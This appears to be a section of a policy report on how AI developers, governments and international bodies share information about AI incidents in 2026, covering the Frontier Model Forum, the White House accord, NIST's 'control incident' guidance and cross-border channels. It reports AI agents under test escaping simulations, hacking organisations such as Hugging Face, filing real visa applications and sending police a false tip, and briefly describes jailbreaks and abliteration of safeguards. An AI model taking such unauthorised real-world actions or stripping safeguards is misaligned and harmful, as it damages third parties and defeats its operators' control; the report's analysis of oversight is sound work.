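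American authorities estimate that Chinese copying of AI models costs US developers billions of dollars in lost revenue a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) mentions the companies' concern about national security but also treats the collaboration as a sign of US-China rivalry. FDD calls the copying industrial espionage.

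The channel probably serves both commercial and safety purposes, but the Forum's definition follows the commercial one more closely because it depends on the owner's consent. Its brief counts distillation as authorised when an open model's licence permits it, though a student trained that way can lose its teacher's safeguards just as easily. A company that copied a model without permission and then added excellent safeguards would still count as an adversary. A defender of the Forum could reply that companies usually keep their strongest models closed, so a copy of one of those adds more danger than a copy of an open model. This is a fair point about the most capable models, but it is weaker for a student trained to summarise documents cheaply.

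The agreement lets members use shared information only for safety and security, but acting against distillation can also serve their commercial interests. If Google tells Anthropic about a network of accounts that is harvesting answers, and Anthropic closes the accounts on its own service, Anthropic protects its revenue and possibly the public. Outsiders could better judge the balance between commercial and safety benefits if members disclosed how many cases involved dangerous abilities, such as hacking or weapons research.

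Antitrust law is also harder to satisfy here than in the hospital case, because the companies are sharing information about a competitor rather than a criminal. They can argue that they are enforcing terms of service that the copier has broken. But when leading companies cooperate to keep challengers from catching up, they come close to what antitrust law exists to prevent, and a court might ask why each company could not enforce its own terms.

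Mistakes are likely too. The Forum acknowledges in its brief that every method it describes also has harmless uses, which makes detection difficult. A university team that asks a model to grade thousands of answers and explain its grades could appear to be copying the model. If one member flagged the team and the others acted on the warning, the team could lose access to several of the best models at once. GIFCT requires its members to let users appeal, but the Forum has published no such requirement.

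### What the Forum's director told Congress

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, made three recommendations on information sharing in testimony to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives on 4 June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

The first recommendation was to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, because trust takes time to build. Meserole named the Forum's agreement, the ISACs and the private arrangements that several developers have with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The advice is plausible, and the IT-ISAC argues much the same. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole promised not to advocate specific measures, but the Forum and the IT-ISAC both run existing channels and so stand to gain from this advice.

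Meserole also asked for clear guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that a company volunteers to the government. He added in a footnote that guidance on adversarial distillation would be "especially valuable". By then the companies had reportedly been sharing information about distillation for at least two months, apparently without being sure of the rules. He did not explain the problem with export controls. It may be that the members' research teams are international, and American rules can treat giving restricted technical information to a foreign citizen as an export, even inside the United States.

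The last recommendation was to prefer "signal" to volume, so that important warnings don't get lost among trivial ones. CISA's automated programme supports this, since its totals rose and fell by millions when a single contributor joined or left. However, a forum that shares only a few carefully chosen warnings is harder for outsiders to assess, because a low number could mean either good judgement or reluctance to share.

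In the same testimony, Meserole argued that the hacking abilities of the newest models had followed a steady trend and should not have surprised anyone, and that policymakers' surprise should be a "wake-up call". By the time of the testimony, the Forum's members had been able to exchange early findings about dangerous capabilities, one of the three subjects of their agreement, for more than a year through a channel that included no governments.

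### Who is still outside

The Forum has said several times that it wants to open the channel to others. In February 2026 it said it intended to try sharing with non-member companies, beginning with other frontier developers. In May it said it was working on this and exploring "appropriate information sharing with government partners". But as of September 2026, its *Publications* page listed no announcement that anyone else had joined. The Forum has not named incident responders among the groups it plans to admit, though they could fall under the "relevant stakeholders" it mentions.

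Governments still receive some information, since members can brief officials directly and some do. The start-up that the group in the hospital case turns to next has no such route and would have to wait for a member to warn it or publish a report.

Admitting more companies would raise the risk of leaks. Six large developers that all want to protect their reputations can expect each other to keep quiet. A wider group would include firms with less to lose from a leak, and perhaps some that the current members suspect of copying them. The Conficker group faced a similar choice when it grew, and vetted its members again. The Forum could also send outsiders less detail than it sends members. For instance, it could warn them that a certain kind of jailbreak is spreading and explain how to test for it, without including the jailbreak's wording.

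### Plans for a standards body

Three of the Forum's six members are also planning a standards body for the industry. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, reports Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. It would write common rules on pre-release tests and on how companies report safety incidents, and would decide what outside auditors must do to qualify.

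The new authority is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA, while the new authority would start without government oversight. According to Stan, the companies had wanted federal oversight until a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese-language summary of the original report in The Information, adds that the heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

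Meta belongs to the Forum, but the planners do not expect the authority's first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models. Some people in the industry fear that the authority's standards will become a barrier to competitors, especially those that release open models. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up organisations to be seen to respond to public concern.

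The plan could also affect what members tell each other in the Forum, since a duty to report can discourage candour. Nobody has yet said what powers the authority would have to enforce its standards. If it can punish a company for an unreported incident, a member that discloses its own failure in the Forum will be telling three competitors that helped create its regulator.

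## The White House and the AI developers after the incidents of 2026

The Frontier Model Forum lets AI developers warn each other without government participation. In the second half of 2026, the US government set up its own channel with the largest developers, mostly through private meetings and voluntary pledges. It did so after several companies disclosed that models they were testing had got into other organisations' computer systems.

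### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI's models compromised part of Hugging Face's systems in July. Anthropic, Google and Meta also said that models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations (Johnson, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four such cases. The instructions described a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

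The developer had more to lose by speaking up in the summer incidents than in the hospital case, where the developer sees someone else's wrongdoing and can at least close the accounts. The summer incidents involved no malicious user to ban. The developer was running the test, held most of the evidence of what had gone wrong, and might have to pay for the damage.

Nobody knows how many incidents there were. According to Johnson, many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, because the tests produce so much data. If those systems miss an escape, the company cannot report it to a forum or a regulator.

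### From testing talks to an accord

At first, the government and the companies talked about testing. In June 2026 the Trump administration said it would ask developers of the most advanced models to submit them voluntarily for government tests up to 30 days before release, according to *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. Because 30 days was the upper limit, a company could comply and still leave the testers very little time.

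On 4 August, staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were due to meet President Trump's advisers at the White House. Four unnamed people told Reuters about the meeting and said it would focus on how the government measures the hacking abilities of American models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the White House the week before. The administration had said little in public about the OpenAI incident except that officials were monitoring it.

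The day before the meeting, the White House said it had finished the details of the tests but did not say whether it would publish them. Many of the details were still confidential on 7 August, when Tucker (2026) wrote in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI.

More reports of incidents appeared in late September, just before technology executives returned to Washington. Gold (2026) predicted in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings* that the executives were "more likely to be fêted than reprimanded". On 29 September the White House presented an accord with the industry, and Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry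 accord*.

The executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI". The law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) points out in *What's In A Name?* that the order left the legal definition unchanged. In government documents the term therefore includes ordinary chatbots, though elsewhere it usually means a system far more capable than any human. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

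Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed the accord, which contains four commitments but no dates. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". It is not legally binding. Nvidia and SpaceX are not members of the Frontier Model Forum, which does include Amazon and Microsoft, neither of which has signed the accord. A warning that the government gives the signatories would therefore not reach Amazon or Microsoft unless somebody passed it on.

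### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said it would coordinate among consumers, AI companies, the government and religious groups (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*).

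The Force had its first case within days, when Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications on a live government website. In response, the Force told AI companies to report and correct any rogue behaviour by their products immediately. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the instruction a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

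Reports of this warning mention no law that the companies would break by staying silent, and no penalty. Officials were again pressing companies to act without a legal order. However, the demand concerned the companies' own conduct rather than their users' speech, so the court cases on jawboning apply less directly.

The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The charter started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. The Force also agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". According to the White House, the Force didn't discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

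Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering and one of the Force's vice chairs, was assigned to design a system for companies to report incidents. Stan writes that the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. If it covers jailbreaks, the developer in the hospital case could report the wording that defeats its safeguards to a federal office. The system would be separate from the planned AI-ISAC.

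The choice of Michael's department could affect what companies say. Like NASA, which collects the aviation industry's voluntary reports, the department does not regulate the companies that would report to it, but it does buy AI systems. A company that hopes for a contract has reason to report promptly, but also to understate its failures.

### Two incidents as tests of speed

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two episodes that show where time is lost. In one, Anthropic's model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised.

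In the other episode, another model that Anthropic was testing sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Anthropic discovered this in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. They complained that the incident had taken roughly two months to detect and report.

Separate clocks run in such cases, one until the company notices, another until it tells the people affected and a third until it tells the government:

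| | Visa applications | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| The model acts | May and August | July |
| The company notices | Date not given | Late September |
| Those affected hear | Date not given; Anthropic told the government itself | Early October |
| The federal government hears | The same notice, since the State Department ran the site | Date not given |

Most of the delay in Philadelphia came before Anthropic knew about the tip, which went undiscovered for at least seven weeks, and possibly nearly three months, between July and late September. Anthropic then gave notice less than three weeks after discovering it, and perhaps within a few days. The Force's demand for immediate disclosure could have shortened only this second period, because a company cannot disclose an incident before finding it. The same is true of California's 15-day limit and New York's coming 72-hour limit, although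 probably neither law would cover a false tip that injured nobody.

The people affected could not easily have been the first to notice the errors. A police officer who receives a false tip has no obvious way to know that an AI model sent it, and an incomplete visa application looks like one that somebody abandoned. In both cases the developer had the best chance of catching the error, by comparing what the model did with what the testers had asked for.

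The dates of the visa applications also suggest that Anthropic could probably have prevented the August filings if it had noticed the problem in May and removed the cause. Without knowing when Anthropic discovered the filings, an outsider can't tell whether the company was slow to notice the problem, fix it or report it. The Force's complaint about "delayed notification" would be fair only if Anthropic had known about the filings for some time before reporting them.

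Anthropic disclosed both episodes. After the first, the government issued a public warning to the whole industry. Another company might conclude that it should report sooner, or that it is safer to keep quiet about a harmless incident that nobody outside it has noticed. Supporters of confidential sharing have long feared the second response.

### What the October guidance asks for

On 16 October, the day after the Force's meeting, NIST and two security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). NIST is the Commerce Department's standards institute and CAISSI's parent agency. The guidance lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, systems that act by themselves towards a goal.

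Its main contribution is the term "control incident", which means an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach limits set by its operator. The limits may be implicit, and the event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. It does not count if the operator or an attacker directed the agent's actions. The AI system is the source of the problem in a control incident, which can also be a cybersecurity incident if the target is a computer system or its information.

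| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent under test breaks into another company's system without instructions | Yes | Yes |
| An agent files a real visa application instead of a practice one | Probably | Probably not, since nobody's system was compromised |
| An engineer finds an open internet connection in a test before the agent uses it | No, but probably a near-miss | Probably not |
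| Users persuade a model to write break-in code for hospital networks | No, because the users asked for it | Arguably, since the definition includes breaches of acceptable-use policies |

The false police tip would probably be a control incident too, because the guidance's examples include unauthorised communication with outsiders, unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised physical movements of machinery.

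A control near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Hoefer argues that a collection of near-misses can show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing, while an accident shows only what failed once. For example, one company might correct the open internet connection in the table and think no more of it, but if five companies reported the same mistake, they would know to check for it before every test.

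The government had been considering a wider range of problems. At a NIST workshop on 14 May with more than 400 participants, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two classes of AI incident in *AI Incident Management*. The first is an attack on an AI system, such as the theft of a model, and the second is harm from an AI system's misuse or malfunction. One of their examples of misuse, a foreign state running hacking operations through several accounts with an AI provider, closely resembles the hospital case. NIST planned separate work on each class.

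The October guidance covers only the part of the second class in which the agent acts without instructions. This is understandable after the summer's disclosures, but it leaves misuse for later. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a workshop report that lists sharing incident information among the areas for future work.

#### Evidence and channels

After an incident, a company should be able to reconstruct what the agent did. Hoefer lists the main requirements: preserve the evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause, write a report on the response and strengthen the controls before the agent resumes work. In the Philadelphia case, the logs should show the instructions the model received, the steps that led it to the police department's website or inbox, and whether a monitoring system raised an alert. They would also show how long the company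 took to notice.

The guidance provides for information to travel in several directions:

- Outsiders should have a channel through which they can tell a developer about an incident.
- The developer should coordinate with the people and organisations affected.
- It should notify the government, and can share both incidents and near-misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA.
- It should also share information publicly.

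The list does not include a direct channel to other developers, who would have to rely on the Frontier Model Forum, a public report or a warning from one of the agencies. It is also unclear how the guidance will fit with Michael's reporting system. Hoefer notes that the Force is looking at a broad range of incidents, including jailbreaks, while the guidance covers a narrower range. A company whose agent breaks out of a test might have to report it under both, as well as to a state office and the EU's AI Office.

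The guidance encourages companies to use independent auditors and evaluators. According to Johnson, critics complain that Anthropic and OpenAI rely on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies do not hire established incident responders. A case like Hugging Face probably needs both an incident response firm, which knows how to trace an intruder through a victim's network, and an organisation like METR, which has more experience of working out why a model behaved as it did.

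Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims of incidents dangerously exposed. The guidance does tell companies to accept reports from outsiders and to coordinate with those affected, but these practices are voluntary, so victims cannot insist on them. Victims who do not know that an AI agent was responsible will also not know to report the incident to the company.

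### Secret standards

The October guidance is public, but the framework for testing models before release received much less publicity. The objection to the framework is that a private understanding between officials and a few large companies can become the standard for a whole industry. Smaller developers cannot prepare for tests they have not seen, and the public cannot tell whether the government would object to a dangerous model or only note its abilities.

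There is a reasonable argument for keeping the government's test questions secret, because companies could train their models to do well on published questions and attackers could learn from them which abilities to look for. But the government could describe the procedure, including which companies take part, how long the tests last and what happens after a bad result, without revealing the questions.

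### Reports that could reach prosecutors

A good incident report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that such a report would be just as useful to a prosecutor, a regulator or somebody suing the company as to an engineer trying to prevent the next incident.

This concern became more concrete in November, when the Justice Department set up an AI task force. The task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is its main link to the Super Intelligence Force, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. So if a company reports a failure to the Force, the next people to hear of it might include officials who decide whether to bring a case.

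The administration does not appear to have promised that prosecutors will not use voluntary reports against the companies that send them. The protections of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may not cover a control incident in which nobody attacked a computer.

Prosecutors need what the developers know, because the group in the hospital case will keep moving from one developer to the next until the authorities identify and arrest its members. Companies also should not gain immunity for serious negligence by mentioning it at a meeting. But neither point requires giving prosecutors every report. They can receive information about an outside attacker while a company's account of its own honest mistake stays with the people who work on safety. The government has not yet said whether Michael's system will make this distinction.

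### The independence of the testing centre

CAISSI helped write the October guidance, and its parent agency is one of the three that receive reports under the guidance. Officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raises concerns about the centre's independence, according to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News.

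The White House has a stake in the centre's findings because it has signed an accord with several of the companies whose models the centre examines, and it wants them to grow quickly. It could prefer a mild assessment of a company it favours, or a harsh one of a company it is quarrelling with. A developer that fears either kind of bias is likely to tell the centre less. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result.

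Defenders of the arrangement can say that the centre has always belonged to the executive branch and that the Commerce secretary already answers to the president. A direct line to the White House could also save time in an emergency. The defence is weaker on the arrangement's informality, because informal instructions may leave no record. A formal instruction usually leaves a document that an inspector general or a court can later read, as happened with some of the FBI's messages to social media companies.

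### The deadlines of 3 December

On 3 December members of the Force met the six signatories and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five:

| What each company is to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
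| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That addresses the kind of failure behind the summer's incidents. But although the Force had demanded immediate disclosure two months earlier, none of the five deadlines is about reporting incidents to the government or anyone else.

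The pledges also remain voluntary. Stan noted on 6 December that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In January, outsiders will be able to check whether each company has announced its timetable, and probably whether it has hired an auditor. They will find it harder to learn what the auditor was allowed to see, because the published commitments don't require the companies to release the findings.

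The same statement shows how little the public learns about these meetings. In it, posted on the social network X, the White House said that officials and companies "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, pose no immediate and widespread threat. The White House did not say what the companies had found or who had checked it, which banks and hospitals that depend on encryption would want to know.

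## International channels for AI incidents

The White House accord covers six American companies, but the group in the hospital case could work from one country, use a model developed in a second and attack a hospital in a third. Governments, companies and non-profits have tried several ways of cooperating across borders. They mostly exchange test methods, definitions and general findings, which are useful before an attack, rather than warnings that one is under way.

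### The network of government AI institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. The institutes are government bodies that test AI models, and they usually need the developer's consent to test one before its release. According to *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025), they promised at their first meeting to share research, their own test results, ways of interpreting results and technical tools "as appropriate".

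The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits "safety" and describes the members' joint work more accurately. In 2025, for example, several institutes tested AI agents together for fraud, leaks of sensitive data and cybersecurity risks. Such exercises show whether institutes that test the same model get the same results.

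Incidents are harder to share. Thurnherr, then at King's College London, gives two reasons. The first is that knowledge used to make models safer can also make them more capable or more dangerous. To find out whether a model can help with an attack, testers must learn how to draw that ability out of it, and a criminal could use the same method. A competitor could also learn from test results which lines of research are worth pursuing.

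The other reason is that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If a developer's secrets leak, the developer may stop giving its own country's institute anything the law does not require. That institute would then have less to share with the others, so one member's carelessness could leave all of them with less information.

Thurnherr suggests asking whether a piece of information is sensitive or proprietary, and whether it could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security if it leaked. If both answers are no and sharing has some benefit, the British and American institutes should share it by default. If either answer is clearly yes, they should keep it out of the network for now, and they should decide uncertain cases individually.

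| Category | Examples | What it could mean in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Definitions of an incident, standards for tests and risk management | Agreeing whether forty closed accounts count as an incident |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, risk forecasts, test results after a model's release | Sharing a test that contains the wording |
| Do not share with the network by default | Detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers, test results before release | Describing a break-in at the developer itself |

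The examples in the middle column are Thurnherr's, and the last column applies them to the hospital case. Thurnherr concludes that the network, as it stood, did not seem the best forum for detailed reports of incidents at leading developers, though members might share less detailed reports or tell a trusted ally directly. This advice is for the two countries with the most to lose from a leak. An institute in Kenya, where hospitals might be attacked with an American model, could reasonably want more detail.

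### The Athens Roundtable's closed session

The institutes also cannot compel a company to fix anything. Experts discussed this problem in London on 4 December 2025 at the Athens Roundtable, a conference run by the non-profit The Future Society. The conference held one closed session on limits that AI should never cross and another on serious incidents. The 36 experts at the incidents session came from 12 countries and included staff of AI companies, national institutes, the OECD and UNESCO. They met under the Chatham House Rule, and the organisers then published an anonymised summary, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*.

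Participants disagreed about what to count as an incident. Some definitions require proven harm while others include near-misses, and some leave out deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended. A company could therefore have to report an event in one country that doesn't count as an incident in another. Most participants wanted countries to share practices, but some doubted that countries with different tolerances for risk could agree on them.

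They also warned that many organisations have response plans that nobody has tested. The summary's main recommendations on channels are:

- Governments should require reports of severe incidents and offer voluntary channels for near-misses.
- Trusted intermediaries, modelled on ISACs, should collect sensitive reports and pass them on in anonymised or combined form.
- Governments should protect companies from antitrust claims when they share safety information, possibly through the Frontier Model Forum.
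- International bodies should set up secure channels for incidents that affect several countries.
- Regulators should run exercises with companies and other organisations to find gaps before a real incident does.

According to the summary, these ideas had "notable support" but no consensus. It doesn't give the number of supporters or distinguish companies from governments, so readers can't tell whether the developers who would have to send the reports agreed. The most practical recommendation would leave enforcement to regulators and technical advice to the institutes, with a formal link between them, because companies might stop cooperating with an institute that could punish them.

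### The Paris Peace Forum's network

A newer body, the Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace (INTAiC), tries to combine what developers and incident responders see. The Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit that convenes governments and other organisations, launched it on 8 July 2026. According to the launch announcement (Paris Peace Forum, 2026), its contributors include experts from Microsoft, the security companies Orange Cyberdefense and WithSecure, the Cyber Threat Alliance and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre.

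INTAiC has two workstreams. One gathers evidence on how attackers use AI and what difference it makes, using a common method so that findings from different countries are comparable. The other looks for ways to organise and fund independent experts who can assess the hacking abilities of AI models.

CyberScoop's *French nonprofit starts global intelligence and research hub for AI cyber threats* reports a more ambitious aim of creating an international quick-response coalition of governments, businesses and civil experts. The launch announcement doesn't mention this aim. Such a coalition would need contact points staffed at night, rules on who may see which information, and a way to decide when an emergency has begun. GIFCT took years to work out such details among companies alone.

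INTAiC's first white paper, the Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026), shows why speed matters by citing a review of more than 750 serious incidents. The fastest intruders took a median of 72 minutes from entering a network to taking data out. A regularly updated report can show hospitals which attacks are becoming common, but it can't reach a hospital within 72 minutes of a break-in.

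The paper also describes a market in which middlemen open pools of fraudulent accounts with AI companies and resell access to them. The forty accounts in the hospital case could belong to such a reseller. If so, closing them would inconvenience many customers without identifying the people who want to attack hospitals. Police might be able to trace the reseller's customers, which is a good reason to connect developers with Interpol, one of the paper's contributors.

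INTAiC promised its first mapping report and a series of briefings by the Forum's annual meeting on 10 and 11 November 2026. INTAiC and CeSIA addressed the second workstream in a second white paper, the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber Capable AI*. They consulted researchers and funders in ten countries about what keeps independent researchers from spotting AI-enabled cyber risks early enough for governments to act. All of this work is analysis, and the quick-response coalition remains an aim.

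### What governments and companies signed in Paris

The day before the Forum's meeting, President Macron hosted talks on AI safety with about 50 participants in Paris and online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. Nine governments and nine companies signed the resulting *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Like the Christchurch Call, it is a public list of promises that governments and companies made together.

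| | Signed |
|---|---|
| Governments | France, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Finland, Norway, Canada, Japan, Bahrain, Sierra Leone |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs |

Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed, nor did any Chinese company. Google and Meta also did not sign, although both joined the White House accord. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both texts.

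The signatories commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They see value in sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents, on control incidents (the term in the US guidance of October 2026) and on early signs of serious harm. They also want to agree on how to classify incidents. But they promise only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". The declaration sets no date and names no contact.

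The promise about testing is easier to check, because outsiders can see in a year whether the promised public repository exists. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Other plans soon followed. The UK wants to take international norms on AI to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026), and France will lead a centre for AI defence resilience with partner nations, according to Euronews' *France to spearhead new AI defence resilience centre with partner nations* (2026).

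### Unofficial talks between rivals

Governments that will not sign a joint text can still let their experts talk. Diplomats call official negotiations Track 1. Track 2 talks bring together academics, retired officials, company staff and other private citizens. Track 1.5 adds serving officials who attend in a private capacity. A participant can try out an idea without committing a government to it, and the government can disown the idea if it goes badly.

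The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had sent people to two confidential meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, is more open about its results. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, participants called for agreements under which national AI safety authorities would cooperate on incident reporting and emergency plans, among other things.

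American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement gave the two countries a procedure for telling each other about an AI incident.

Unofficial talks are suited to definitions, test methods and questions such as what each side would regard as an emergency. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Geneva Graduate Institute, draws on expert surveys and interviews. It finds that incident reporting and shared classifications of risk are among the most feasible subjects for cooperation in the near future, because neither requires anyone to reveal sensitive details. It also recommends involving the teams that develop models rather than relying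 on companies' policy staff, who may not be able to answer technical questions.

A useful warning often contains sensitive details. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model for a largely automated spying campaign. Describing its evidence at a meeting with Chinese officials might have shown the attackers how to avoid detection next time. A Chinese developer would have the same worry about American intelligence agencies. The two sides could more safely exchange information about criminals whom neither government protects, or about accidents such as an agent escaping from a test.

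### Which confidence-building measures exist

Many of these proposals go back to a workshop that OpenAI and a research lab at the University of California, Berkeley, held in 2023. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) published the results as *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. Confidence-building measures are steps that rivals take to avoid misreading each other, and they became common during the Cold War. A hotline is the best-known example. If an AI agent accidentally broke into another country's power grid, officials could call to explain the mistake before that country treated it as an attack.

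The workshop proposed six measures, which have made uneven progress:

| Measure | In operation | Announced or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Military hotlines and a UN directory of contacts for cyber incidents, neither built for AI | INTAiC's quick-response coalition |
| Incident sharing | The Frontier Model Forum's agreement, among six American companies | The Paris Declaration's cooperation mechanism, if the signatories decide they want one |
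| Published descriptions of models and their risks | Many developers release them with new models | A promise in Paris to disclose capabilities and known risks |
| Marking AI-generated content | Several developers do this, though people can remove some marks | |
| Joint testing and exercises | The institutes' joint tests | Incident exercises of the kind the Athens summary recommends |
| Sharing data sets and evaluations | Some public test tools, such as the British institute's Inspect | The Paris repository |

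Measures that a company or institute can carry out alone or with allies have advanced furthest, whereas a hotline works only if a rival answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, although a direct line had linked the two militaries since 2008.

The UN directory is the closest thing to a worldwide contact list. Countries discussed it in July 2026 at the first substantive meeting of a permanent UN forum on cybersecurity, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. China and the United States are both UN members, so neither has to join a group led by the other. But the directory connects governments, so a developer would first have to persuade its own government to make the call.

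At a roundtable during the same meeting, a Singaporean official suggested revisiting the norms for state behaviour in cyberspace that UN experts agreed in 2015 and asking what each means for AI. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that ten days of meetings a year would not solve the problem. The remarks come from an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace*.

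### Models that anyone can download

A channel that relies on a developer to close accounts can't stop a group that runs a model on its own computers. If the group in the hospital case downloaded a Chinese model whose weights are public, the developer would have no accounts to close and would not see the group's requests. The group could also remove the model's safeguards, for example through abliteration, which finds the internal pattern that makes a model refuse requests and deletes it. According to INTAiC's white paper, malicious activity is moving towards such models, and defenders lose sight of it as it moves.

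A channel without Chinese developers could still do a lot to counter this attack. Responders can share the program and internet addresses that the group used, whichever model wrote the code. Government institutes can test a model whose weights are public without asking its developer. In September 2025 the American testing centre reported that, under a common jailbreak, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The centre is part of a government that competes with China over AI, but other institutes can download the same weights and repeat the test.

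Even a cooperative Chinese developer could not recall the copies. The Paris Declaration reflects this limit, since developers promise to be able to shut down only models "within their control". Leaving out the Chinese developer therefore makes little difference to the attack already under way.

Leaving developers out of a forum does more harm before a model's release than after it, because only the developer can decide to delay the model, remove dangerous material from its training data or make its safeguards harder to strip out. If a forum finds that attackers prefer a certain model and doesn't tell the company that made it, the next version may have the same weakness. The company may also have noticed a dangerous ability before release, and a warning at that point would have given defenders time to prepare.

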